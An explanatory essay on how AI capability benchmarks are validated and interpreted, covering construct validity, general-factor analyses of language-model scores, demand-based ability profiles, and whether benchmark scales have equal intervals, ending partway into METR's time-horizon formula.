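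The scoring step is the inference from the marks to the model's actual performance on these questions. It assumes that the answer key is right, that the grader applied it properly, and that the model had no help beyond what the test allows. Mathematicians could support the inference by re-marking a sample of the answers and inspecting the record of the run. A typical reason for it to fail is a faulty key. If 25 of the reference answers are wrong, the model may have answered anywhere from 425 to 475 questions correctly, for a true score between 85% and 95%.

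Generalisation extends the result from these 500 questions to all questions of the same kind. The firm has to assume that the questions are a fair sample and that the model hadn't seen them before. With 500 independently chosen questions, chance gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a fresh set should give a score between about 87% and 93%. The best evidence would be a result in that range on newly written questions. When this inference fails, the usual reason is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen some of the questions. If 300 of them had leaked and the model remembered their answers, it solved only 150 of the other 200, or 75%.

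The largest step is extrapolation from benchmark questions to real engineering. A benchmark question usually contains everything needed to answer it, whereas an engineer may have to find the relevant load in a drawing, choose a formula, convert units and notice that a supplier's figure is implausible. The firm assumes that a model that can do the mathematics can also handle these other tasks, or that someone else will. To test this, the firm could take 200 finished jobs whose results its engineers have verified, remove the answers and have the model redo the calculations. If it did this with many models and found that benchmark scores predicted success on the jobs, it could judge the next model from the benchmark alone.

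The claim drawn from a score could fail if the model is good at algebra but often misreads drawings. It could also fail because real jobs are long. If a calculation has ten steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and nothing catches the errors, it will get the whole calculation right about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it will get the whole calculation right about 90% of the time.

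In the last step, the firm decides to trust the model, assuming that the remaining errors are rare and mild enough to accept. Suppose the model gets 2% of real calculations wrong, the firm does 1,000 a year, and a reviewer catches four errors in five. Of the 20 wrong results, 4 will get through. That may be fine for rough cost estimates but not for the strength of a bridge. The firm also needs to compare this with what would happen without the model, since its engineers make mistakes too. A trial in which some teams use the model and others don't would provide the evidence. The firm's assumption could fail if reviewers check less carefully after months of correct results, because far more than 4 errors might then get through.

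Even if the firm's argument fails at the extrapolation step, the claim "this model answers about 90% of questions like these correctly" may still be true, and that may be all a company selling homework help needs.

### Freiesleben's case for networks

In the firm's argument, "engineering calculations" at least refers to work that people can collect and mark. Claims that a model can reason are harder to test because people disagree about what reasoning includes. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers who make such claims should return to Cronbach and Meehl.

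Freiesleben thinks the causal account demands too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. Researchers studying models' inner workings have found mechanisms for narrow tasks and concepts, such as addition and the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. A defender of the causal account could conclude that we should stop attributing capabilities to models, but Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because capability terms help people describe and predict what models do. The defender could instead identify a capability with the behaviour itself, but success on one kind of task doesn't cause success on another, so only correlations would be left.

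Messick and Kane's approach avoids the question of whether the measured attribute exists, but Freiesleben objects that it focuses on what people infer from a score and does little to help them work out what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a theoretical network to support them.

Freiesleben suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities as a starting network. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. Reasoning is a weighted combination of tasks such as continuing sequences, solving logical syllogisms and planning several moves ahead. It should correlate with working memory but not, in Freiesleben's simplified example, with emotional intelligence. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score and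 check whether the scores of many models show these relations. If they don't, either the benchmarks or the network must change, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

Borsboom objects that correlations are never enough to show that a test measures something. Freiesleben replies that if a real cause exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so finding them is at least necessary. If there is no such cause, the correlations still give us some reason to use the vocabulary we use for humans.

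### How much of the network exists for reasoning in AI

Only pieces of a network exist so far. Truong and Koyejo sketch one in which better reasoning goes with better performance on logic puzzles and mathematical proofs, with general intelligence, and with education. The first two links apply easily to AI, but the third is harder to apply because it isn't obvious whether the equivalent of education is more text, more computation or more reinforcement learning. Truong and Koyejo say that AI researchers still need theories of which capabilities should be related, which should be independent, how they grow with training and how they transfer between fields.

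One link in the network has good experimental support. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on competition mathematics more than doubled when it could reason at length before answering. If the score rose because the extra text lets the model reason, the gain should be much smaller on questions that only require recalling a fact. Cronbach and Meehl wanted a network to produce predictions like this one, which could turn out false.

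The human theory already fits language models badly in one respect. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that these models can score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory, two abilities that are correlated in people. This could mean that the memory tests don't suit language models, or that reasoning works differently in them.

Correlations across AI models are also easy to misread, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Even if reasoning and emotional intelligence are unrelated, tests of the two will probably correlate, although there should be no such correlation under the example network.

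Psychologists haven't done much better. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few of them use networks to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Even a good network doesn't guarantee a good test. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) describes an instrument in which one AI model grades another on nine cognitive dimensions. For each dimension, the grader gives six separate judgements, supporting excerpts, its reasoning and a confidence score. The paper aims to validate the instrument separately from the theory behind the dimensions, since a grader can be unreliable even if the theory is sound.

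### Three claims from one benchmark

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the claim instead of the construct. They quote Cronbach and Meehl's remark that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In their framework, an evaluator first states the claim and then decides whether it concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which cannot. The further the claim is from what the test measured, the more evidence it needs.

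Their main case study is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest claim to draw from a high score is that the model can answer such questions accurately. This is almost exactly what GPQA tests, so the main issues are whether the questions cover these subjects properly and whether the result holds in other settings. Experts wrote the questions, which helps, but the selection may neglect some topics. Even this claim depends on the answer key, in which Hu and colleagues later found errors.

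A broader claim is that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general, including those that aren't multiple choice. To support this claim, the evaluator must also show that GPQA scores predict success on such questions. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest comparing the scores with results on real graduate exams and tracking how models do on later scientific work. They relied only on the original GPQA paper, which contained no such evidence.

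The broadest claim is that the model has general reasoning abilities that go beyond current human specialisms. This claim is about a construct, so the evaluator must show that GPQA covers the main parts of reasoning, that its scores agree with other tests of reasoning, and that they don't just reflect knowledge or memory. Salaudeen and colleagues find that none of this has been established. They say AI evaluation lacks an explicit nomological network for AI constructs, and Freiesleben makes the same complaint.

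A claim can be true even if a particular score doesn't support it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief on the same framework, gives the example of someone who sees a model's results on International Mathematical Olympiad problems and concludes that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The results don't establish this, but other evidence might, such as original proofs that pass a computer check.

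### One set of answers under four theories

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Jo and Wilson (2025) argue that every evaluator already relies on a theory of capability, usually without saying so. For example, reporting the percentage of correct answers treats capability as average performance and every question as equally informative. Item response theory treats capability as an unobserved ability. Other theories treat it as a set of separate skills. For instance, a model needs both addition and subtraction to answer 3 + 4 − 1, and a wrong answer doesn't show which one it lacks.

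Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks, using several wordings of each, and analysed the answers under four theories. The average-score theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on a sarcasm-recognition task as on another task, and a lower estimated ability on the sarcasm task because that task's questions were easier.

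The results from the two theories based on skills differed more, although both analyses used the same model answers. One theory could explain poor film recommendations only by weak social reasoning. The other could also explain them by a lack of general knowledge about the world, and it gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

Jo and Wilson say that no theory is strictly better than the others, and they propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would state their choices. The card covers what a higher score means, which skills the tasks require, which sources of variation the evaluator averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another theory. They accept that developers sometimes just want a quick number to guide their work, but point out that people often use such numbers to support much broader claims.

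Stating the theory doesn't show that it is right. Someone who wants to claim that a model is good at social reasoning needs a reason to prefer one of the two analyses. One test would be to give the models the relevant facts about the films. If their recommendations then improved a lot, the problem was probably a lack of knowledge.

### Whether modest claims pass too easily

If validity belongs to the claim drawn from a score, anyone can achieve it by claiming less. "This model answered 450 of these 500 questions correctly" is easy to defend but almost useless. A company could build a poor benchmark, claim very little from its scores and truthfully say that the claim is valid.

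Salaudeen and colleagues see the ability to claim less as an advantage. Nobody can build a new evaluation for every claim, so it helps to know which claims an imperfect one supports. Because this ability can be abused, Kane requires the argument to be complete, so it must cover the interpretation and use that people actually propose. If the company also advertises the model as an expert mathematician, it has to defend that claim.

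This answer is less effective when readers infer the larger claim themselves. Freiesleben notes that people understand "reasoning" as they would for a human and assume related abilities come with it. A company can make a modest claim using that word and benefit from the assumption without stating it. Kane's procedure works best when someone, such as a buyer or a regulator, has to write down what they are relying on.

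It is also risky to accept a score for a use without knowing what it measures, as Salaudeen and colleagues allow. In their view, if olympiad scores reliably predict accuracy on university linear algebra, one may use them for that even if nobody agrees on what they measure. But without knowing why the prediction works, we can't tell when it will stop working. It might fail as soon as developers train their models on large numbers of olympiad problems. Borsboom's demand for a cause helps here, because if we knew the cause, we would know which changes to worry about.

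### What this adds for general capability

A school can build a fair arithmetic test by sampling from its curriculum, but general capability has no curriculum to sample from. Epoch's benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and someone who thinks general capability includes nursing a patient or running a household won't accept them as a fair sample. Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validity for properties that no set of tasks fully defines. But people can validate a test in public only if they accept the same network of laws linking the property to other properties and to observations, and they don't share such a network for general capability.

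Validity theorists can replace "Claude Fable 5.2 is the most capable model" with claims that people can settle without agreeing on what general capability is. One is that the model will probably beat those with lower index values on a new benchmark similar to the ones in the index. The formula's good fit to most existing benchmarks supports this. Another is that the model can do an employee's work at Epoch, but Epoch's own trials are evidence against this.

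The choice of claim has legal effects when regulators use benchmarks. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, and developers of those models have extra duties. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the classification may create a false sense of security if the benchmarks don't capture risk. A regulator worried about cyberattacks and one worried about mass unemployment would need different benchmarks, and they could not determine from any statistical result which danger matters more.

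## Whether AI capability has one dimension or many

If all AI abilities rose and fell together, any sound benchmark would rank models in the same order, and a regulator could use one number to assess the risks of both cyberattacks and unemployment. If abilities vary separately, a single number hides differences that the regulator may need to see.

Psychologists have argued about whether human ability has one dimension or many since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. Spearman attributed this pattern, which psychologists call a positive manifold, to a single general ability he called g. The average correlation between two human ability tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

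### From correlations to a general factor

Principal component analysis replaces each model's benchmark scores with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the difference between models as possible. We first rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a variance of 1, so five benchmarks have a total variance of 5. The first principal component is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those whose squared weights add up to 1. The second is the one with the largest variance among those that are also uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

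If every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the total variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If every pair of five benchmarks correlates at 0.5, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 60%, of the variance in standardized scores, and each of the other four explains 10%. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, each of the five components would explain 20%.

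Factor analysis instead assumes that each score has two parts, one from factors shared with other benchmarks and one specific to that benchmark, including noise. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with a factor. When one factor accounts for everything the benchmarks share, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. If every correlation is 0.5, each loading is therefore about 0.71. The square of the loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for, which here is 50%. The other method gives 60% for the same scores, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

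Even random data has a largest component, so researchers often use Horn's parallel analysis to decide how many components to keep. They shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real correlation between benchmarks, and repeat this thousands of times. They keep a component only if it is larger than the corresponding component in nearly all of the shuffled datasets.

### Different causes of the same correlations

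On Spearman's account, a general ability causes the correlations. If twelve tests each have a loading of 0.854 on this ability, every pair will have a correlation of 0.73.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without any general ability. If there are 1,000 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on 730 of them at random, two tests will share about 533 skills. That is 73% of the skills each test uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.73. Factor analysis will produce a strong general factor, but a model's score on it will only reflect how many of the skills the model has.

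Abilities can also strengthen one another. A child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook, and mathematics then makes science books easier to read. Suppose two abilities have unrelated starting levels, and each ends up at its starting level plus half the final level of the other. The final levels will have a correlation of 0.8. In 2006, the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation for human intelligence and called it mutualism.

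All three accounts can produce the same table of correlations, so no analysis of that table can distinguish them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a capacity that causes it. For language models, a causal general factor might come from their common design and their training to predict text. The correlations might instead come from overlapping training data or from newer models being better.

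### How strong the factor is

The best-known earlier study is *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* by Ilić and Gignac (2024). They took results for 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations between scores on 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people.

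Nine of the twelve tests used questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, and three of those nine drew on the same set of elementary mathematics questions. Ilić and Gignac also dropped some questions that models with higher total scores were no more likely to answer correctly, which makes a general factor more likely to appear. They accept that the narrow range of tests may have inflated the factor, but point out that even the verbal tests in a standard human intelligence battery correlate only 0.55 to 0.60 with one another.

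A single factor did not fit the data well, and neither did the original hypothesis of four broad abilities under a general one. The accepted model has a general factor, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests.

Ilić and Gignac call the general factor "artificial general ability", a neutral term, because they leave open whether it is intelligence. Under the definition they use, intelligence shows in performance on novel tasks, and a language model may have trained on a lot of material resembling the test. A high score could then reflect achievement, as a good mark on a history exam does. In earlier work, Gignac and a colleague argued that "artificial achievement" might describe current models better than "artificial intelligence".

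Newer and more varied benchmarks give a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

They also gave ten models three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. The models' average score on the three tests correlated 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, in which the model completes a grid of abstract shapes shown as an image, correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average. This test may measure a separate visual ability that standard benchmarks mostly miss. But with only ten models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the test could also be quite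 closely related to the benchmarks.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, compared several possible structures using more than 4,000 AI models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. It tested how well each structure predicted held-out answers. With a single ability, the statistical model gave a right answer a higher probability of being correct than a wrong one 90% of the time. Adding a specific ability for each benchmark raised this to 95%. Six unrelated abilities also reached 95% but could not reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. The best overall structure therefore had a strong general factor and smaller specific ones.

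The specific factors can matter a lot in practice. After adjusting for size and other differences, Hardy and colleagues found that models set up to follow instructions in a chat format scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but 0.22 units lower on the general factor. When they ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average, only one model from the top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of that group stayed in the top 10%.

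### Newer and larger models are better at everything

Two benchmarks can correlate strongly just because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Suppose average scores on two benchmarks rise by 10 points a year over five years of releases, and that scores of models released in the same year have a standard deviation of 5 points on each benchmark, with no correlation between the two. Across all five years, the benchmarks will have a correlation of 0.89.

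Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date. The study covers 19 models and five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores, and release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. Krakauer fitted a straight line of score against release date for each benchmark and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks remained positive. So the models that were unusually good for their date on one benchmark tended to be unusually good on the others too.

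Bigger models are usually better. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns of the University of Oxford argues that the general factor in earlier studies mostly reflects model size. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including spotting sarcasm, counting objects and tracking items as people swap them. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together.

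Kearns then converted the scores with an S-shaped curve like the one in the Epoch Capabilities Index, adjusted for guessing. Kearns also included model size, measured by the logarithm of the number of parameters, as an influence on every capability. With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. They seem to correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning and common sense, and to keeping track of many steps.

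Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by size, but the thesis also contains evidence against this. With the S-shaped curve and no information about size, the split was 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with size included. The curve therefore broke up the dominant factor. The factors can also correlate with one another, and the three largest all rise with size, so there could still be a general factor above them.

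Model size explains part of the correlation between tasks. When Kearns subtracted what size predicts, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is close to the figure for human tests. But it isn't obvious that we should subtract the effect of size. If adding parameters gives a model more general ability, the subtraction removes some of the ability we wanted to measure. Correcting for release date has the same problem. The corrections show that models of the same size or age still differ in a general way, but they can't show whether the general improvement from one year to the next has one cause or many.

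Correcting for size or date also doesn't remove the correlation that comes from shared data and from the choice of benchmarks. Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, so a gap in that text may lower many models' scores on the same tasks. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of a few originals, so a sample of thousands is less informative than its size suggests. And people adopt a benchmark because it separates the models available at the time. As with individual questions, designers would probably fix or drop a test on which stronger models did worse, so some of the positive correlation among the remaining benchmarks comes from how they were selected.

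### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell. Until early 2024, developers mostly took the same approach of building larger models and using more data, which improved everything together. They then began to specialise, and some released reasoning models. Krakauer divided the models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science.

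| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% would be important if it were reliable, but the last period has only four models. Krakauer could not run parallel analysis on so few and describes the result as suggestive. For the seven models of the previous period, shuffled scores gave a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce a figure that high even more often. The last row is therefore compatible with a weaker general factor, an unchanged one, or none.

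The comparison between the two middle periods is better evidence, but still weak, because each period has only seven models. With the science benchmark included, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer considers this drop a real divergence between models. But a 77% share corresponds to an average correlation between benchmarks of about 0.71, and with seven models, the 95% interval for a single correlation of that size runs from about −0.1 to 0.95.

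Saturation could produce the same decline. Average performance rose from 59% to 80% between these periods, and on some benchmarks the best models were close to the maximum score. When most models score between 85% and 92%, faulty questions and luck account for more of the differences between them. Correlations then fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

As further evidence of specialisation, Krakauer reports that seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative after the first component was subtracted, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off, in which "increasing capability on one dimension comes at the expense of another", but the subtraction would produce this average by itself. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so what is left of each model's five scores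 must add up to nearly zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark must therefore be below zero on others. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

The pattern around that average may still be meaningful. Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate science, and school mathematics with programming, perhaps because long reasoning helps more with hard problems than with routine ones. But parallel analysis did not support a second component in any sample large enough to test.

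### Measuring a profile instead

All these studies get their dimensions from the scores of whatever models and benchmarks happen to be available. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong place to start. It compares a capability to the fragility of a glass, which we measure by applying more and more force and recording when the glass breaks, not by averaging over a collection of accidents. To measure a capability, we should similarly decide what makes a task demanding, vary that demand, and record how the success rate changes.

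An average score combines different sources of difficulty. Suppose half the questions on an arithmetic test have very long numbers and the other half have many steps. Model A gets 90% of the long-number questions and 30% of the many-step ones right, and model B does the reverse. Both score 60%. If long-number questions made up 80% of the test, A would score 78% and B 42%, although neither model had changed. A business that adds long columns of figures needs to know about this difference, but can't learn it from the 60% scores.

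Voudouris and colleagues make the same complaint about item response theory. It estimates each question's difficulty only from how many models fail it, so it can't explain what makes the question hard. They admit that nobody yet has a good theory of which features make a task difficult for language models, and they regard finding one as the main scientific problem.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Lexin Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), is the most developed attempt to build such profiles. It uses 18 scales. Eleven measure cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. Unusualness matters because a model may have memorised the answer to a common question. The amount of material matters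 because getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, even though each requires the same arithmetic.

Each scale has a written rubric that describes the levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three example questions per level. The well-known psychological puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Human experts would take too long to rate every question, so a language model applies the rubrics, and the researchers compare its ratings with human ones. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the collection has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, with 18 ratings per question and 289,944 ratings in total.

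To get a model's profile, the researchers run it on these questions and plot its success rate against the level of each demand. The curve normally falls as the demand rises, and the ability score summarises how high the demand can get before the model tends to fail. Unlike ability scores from factor analysis, these scores don't depend on which other models are in the sample. They also use the same scale as the task ratings, so people can compare the two directly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 that faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4, and its strength in the third ability won't make up the difference.

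Most factor models add up an AI model's strengths and weaknesses, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Profiles don't assume this. For example, a lawyer who reasons brilliantly but doesn't know the relevant statute may still lose the case.

The profiles of 15 language models showed differences that a single score would hide. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Training models to reason at length mainly improved logical and quantitative reasoning, learning and abstraction, and, more surprisingly, the understanding of other minds. If different methods improve different abilities, reporting those abilities separately has practical value, even if they correlate strongly across models.

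Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. For each model, they trained a predictor on the questions' demand levels and compared it with predictors that used the questions' text. The predictors based on demand levels did better, especially on tasks and benchmarks absent from the training data. This is good evidence that the ratings capture some of what makes questions hard. It doesn't establish that 18 dimensions are better than one, because a single overall difficulty rating might also have beaten the text-based predictors.

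### When one number is enough

A shop that sells boxes of one shape in different sizes can describe each box with one number, even though every box has three dimensions. One number is no longer enough when the shop adds a long, thin box for posters. Similarly, a defender of general scores can accept that AI capability has many dimensions and still maintain that one score can describe most current models, because their abilities are in roughly the same proportions.

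A single number is better at comparing models that are far apart in general capability than models that are close. Scores on a typical test in Ilić and Gignac's sample had a standard deviation of 20 points. Predicting a model's score from a factor that accounts for 66% of the variance reduces the typical error from 20 points to about 12. That is close to the 10-point error of the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is also known to predict some software and image tasks poorly. A 12-point error is tolerable when one model would score about 30% and another about 80%, but it can easily exceed the difference in general scores between the two leading models in any month.

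Adding dimensions does not necessarily improve predictions either, because each one must be estimated from noisy scores. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and predicted the best models' results on it from the other 18. The new five-factor model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for five principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. But both methods predicted far better than size did, so the benchmark scores contain useful information that size does not.

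A study by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, which Kearns describes, gives evidence both for one dimension and for several. Across 77 models, the first principal component of scores on seven benchmarks accounted for about 80% of the variance. Predictions of how stronger models would do on other complex tasks worked best with three components, which together accounted for about 97%.

One way to find out how many numbers are needed is to compare models with the same general score and similar release dates. Some will have done better than expected on existing programming benchmarks. If those models also do better than the others on a new programming benchmark that no developer has seen, programming should be measured separately. If the advantage disappears, it was probably noise or preparation for particular tests, and the general score was enough. This comparison would require several dozen models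 and benchmarks that none of them has saturated. The 18 scales could be tested similarly, by checking whether they predict success on new tasks better than one overall difficulty rating does.

Finding out why abilities are correlated requires an experiment. A developer could train several copies of the same model, give one extra training in mathematics, and compare them all on benchmarks in unrelated fields. On Thomson's account, the extra training should help only on tests that use the skills it taught. If abilities strengthen one another, the gains should spread to other fields as the copies continue to learn. Spearman's account predicts that some changes to a model will raise each test score in proportion to that test's loading on the general factor. If every kind of extra training helped only in its own field, the general factor in published scores would mostly reflect developers working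 on all fields at once.

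## Whether equal steps on a scale are equal gains in capability

A single number can rank AI models correctly without showing whether AI progress is speeding up, steady or slowing. Judging the pace of progress means comparing one gain with another, which requires an interval scale, on which equal steps in the number are equal gains in capability.

### Three scores and three verdicts

Suppose a company releases one model a year, and the first three score 5%, 15% and 30% on the same benchmark. The gains are 10 and then 15 percentage points, so progress seems to be speeding up.

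We can now convert the scores with the logistic link function, the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its inverse turns a score p into ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success. The odds are 1 to 19 for the first model, 3 to 17 for the second and 3 to 7 for the third, so they grow by a factor of 3.4 and then by 2.4. Their logarithm rises by 1.21 and then by 0.89, so progress seems to be slowing on this scale.

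Another curve, the log-log link, turns p into −ln(−ln p). It suits tasks that a model fails if it makes even one fatal mistake. If such mistakes happen at random, −ln p is the average number per task, which is 3.0 for the first model, 1.9 for the second and 1.2 for the third. The second and third models each make about 37% fewer than the one before. On the log-log scale, the gains are 0.46 and 0.45, so progress seems steady.

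We can't tell from the benchmark which curve is right. Each model has one score and one unknown capability, so any rising curve fits perfectly if we place the three models where it reaches 5%, 15% and 30%. Testing more models doesn't help, because each new score comes with another unknown capability.

### What overlapping benchmarks can show

Testing the same models on a second benchmark can help. Suppose the first model scores 28% on an easier benchmark. If both benchmarks have logistic curves with the same slope, the other two models should score 57% and 76%. If both have log-log curves with the same slope, they should score 45% and 60%, a difference large enough to see easily.

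But the ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, which nearly removes the difference. Suppose the three models score 28%, 45% and 60%, as the log-log curve predicts. A logistic curve that is about a third less steep on the easier benchmark comes within one percentage point of every score, well below the ECI formula's typical error of about ten points. So both curves fit, but one shows progress slowing and the other shows steady progress.

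With enough data, researchers can sometimes choose between curves. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of chess. Chess statisticians used to assume that players' performances follow a bell curve, but they switched to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the bell curve allowed. The two curves differ most in such rare results, and on AI benchmarks, results near 0% and 100% are too noisy to help much. Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at both ends, R² barely changed, from 0.8641 to 0.8683. With the straight line, our company's progress sped up.

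### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

Lewis argues more broadly against judging the size of AI progress from a chart. A score is linked to whatever the test measures, which is in turn linked to the capability we care about. Ranking models only requires both links to be positive on the whole, but comparing the sizes of gains requires both to be almost as exact as physical laws.

Equal steps on a scale are sometimes equal gains in capability. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. We can measure a footballer's running speed just as exactly, but a footballer who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Lewis thinks that all current measures of AI resemble running speed in football. They are related to capability, but nobody knows how much more capable a system is when its score rises by a given amount.

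For the ECI, even the first link depends on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which the formula can only shift or stretch. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, for example, a rise from 27% to 50% must count as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis accepts that a different link function would change the details of the ECI chart more than its broad outline. But the outline is little evidence for the intervals, because replacing the index values with the models' ranks gives nearly the same picture. The ranks and index values correlate at about 0.97.

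### Elo, Rasch and Mokken scales

In chess, a difference between two Elo ratings has a definite meaning. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, counting a draw as half a win. This holds for both beginners and grandmasters. We can also convert each rating into a strength, so that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. Doubling a player's strength then doubles their odds against every opponent, which makes strength a ratio scale.

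Rating by the odds of winning works well for chess, because being good at chess is nearly the same thing as winning games, but it works less well for AI. If model A beats model B in 999 of 1,000 programming contests, its odds of winning are 999 to 1, but it need not be 999 times as good at programming. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will almost always hire Alice, while one who can only detect differences of 50% will choose her only slightly more often than Bob. Alice's rating therefore depends heavily on the employer, even though she is 10% more productive than Bob in both cases.

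The Rasch model applies the same idea to tests, with questions as the opponents. An AI model of capability C answers a question of difficulty D correctly with probability σ(C − D), where σ is the logistic curve. One more unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every question, easy or hard, and in this sense equal steps on the scale are equal gains. The gap between two AI models should then be the same whichever questions we use to estimate it. We can check this by estimating the gap once from the easier half of a test and once from the harder half.

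Each step on a scale multiplies the odds of success by the same factor only if every question has the same slope and nothing except capability and difficulty affects the odds. The ECI doesn't meet the first condition, since one index point raises the odds by about 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI. Evaluators could try to build a set of benchmarks with equal slopes, but the scale would still measure success at answering test questions. If Ann gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and Ben gets 4, Ann's odds are 2.25 times Ben's, but that doesn't make her 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

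Michell also raised a puzzle about the Rasch model, which gets its intervals from the randomness in the answers. If the questions were perfect, every AI model with ability above a question's difficulty would get it right, and every one below would get it wrong. A model that passed ten questions would then be better than one that passed nine, but the results would not show how much better. Getting intervals from randomness is reasonable if ability is itself probabilistic, but less so if the randomness comes from faulty questions or other noise.

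Mokken scaling lets the curves take any shape, as long as the chance of success on each question never falls as ability rises. Far more datasets can meet this condition, but the resulting scale gives only the order of the models. It would fit the data equally well with the company's second model just above the first or just below the third.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon seems to avoid these problems, because its unit is time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take on tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The model may finish those tasks much sooner.

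To find the human times, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. When it has no such times for a task, it usually estimates the length. The version in use in early 2026 had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. METR (2026) gives the formula it fits to each model's results:

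success rate = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

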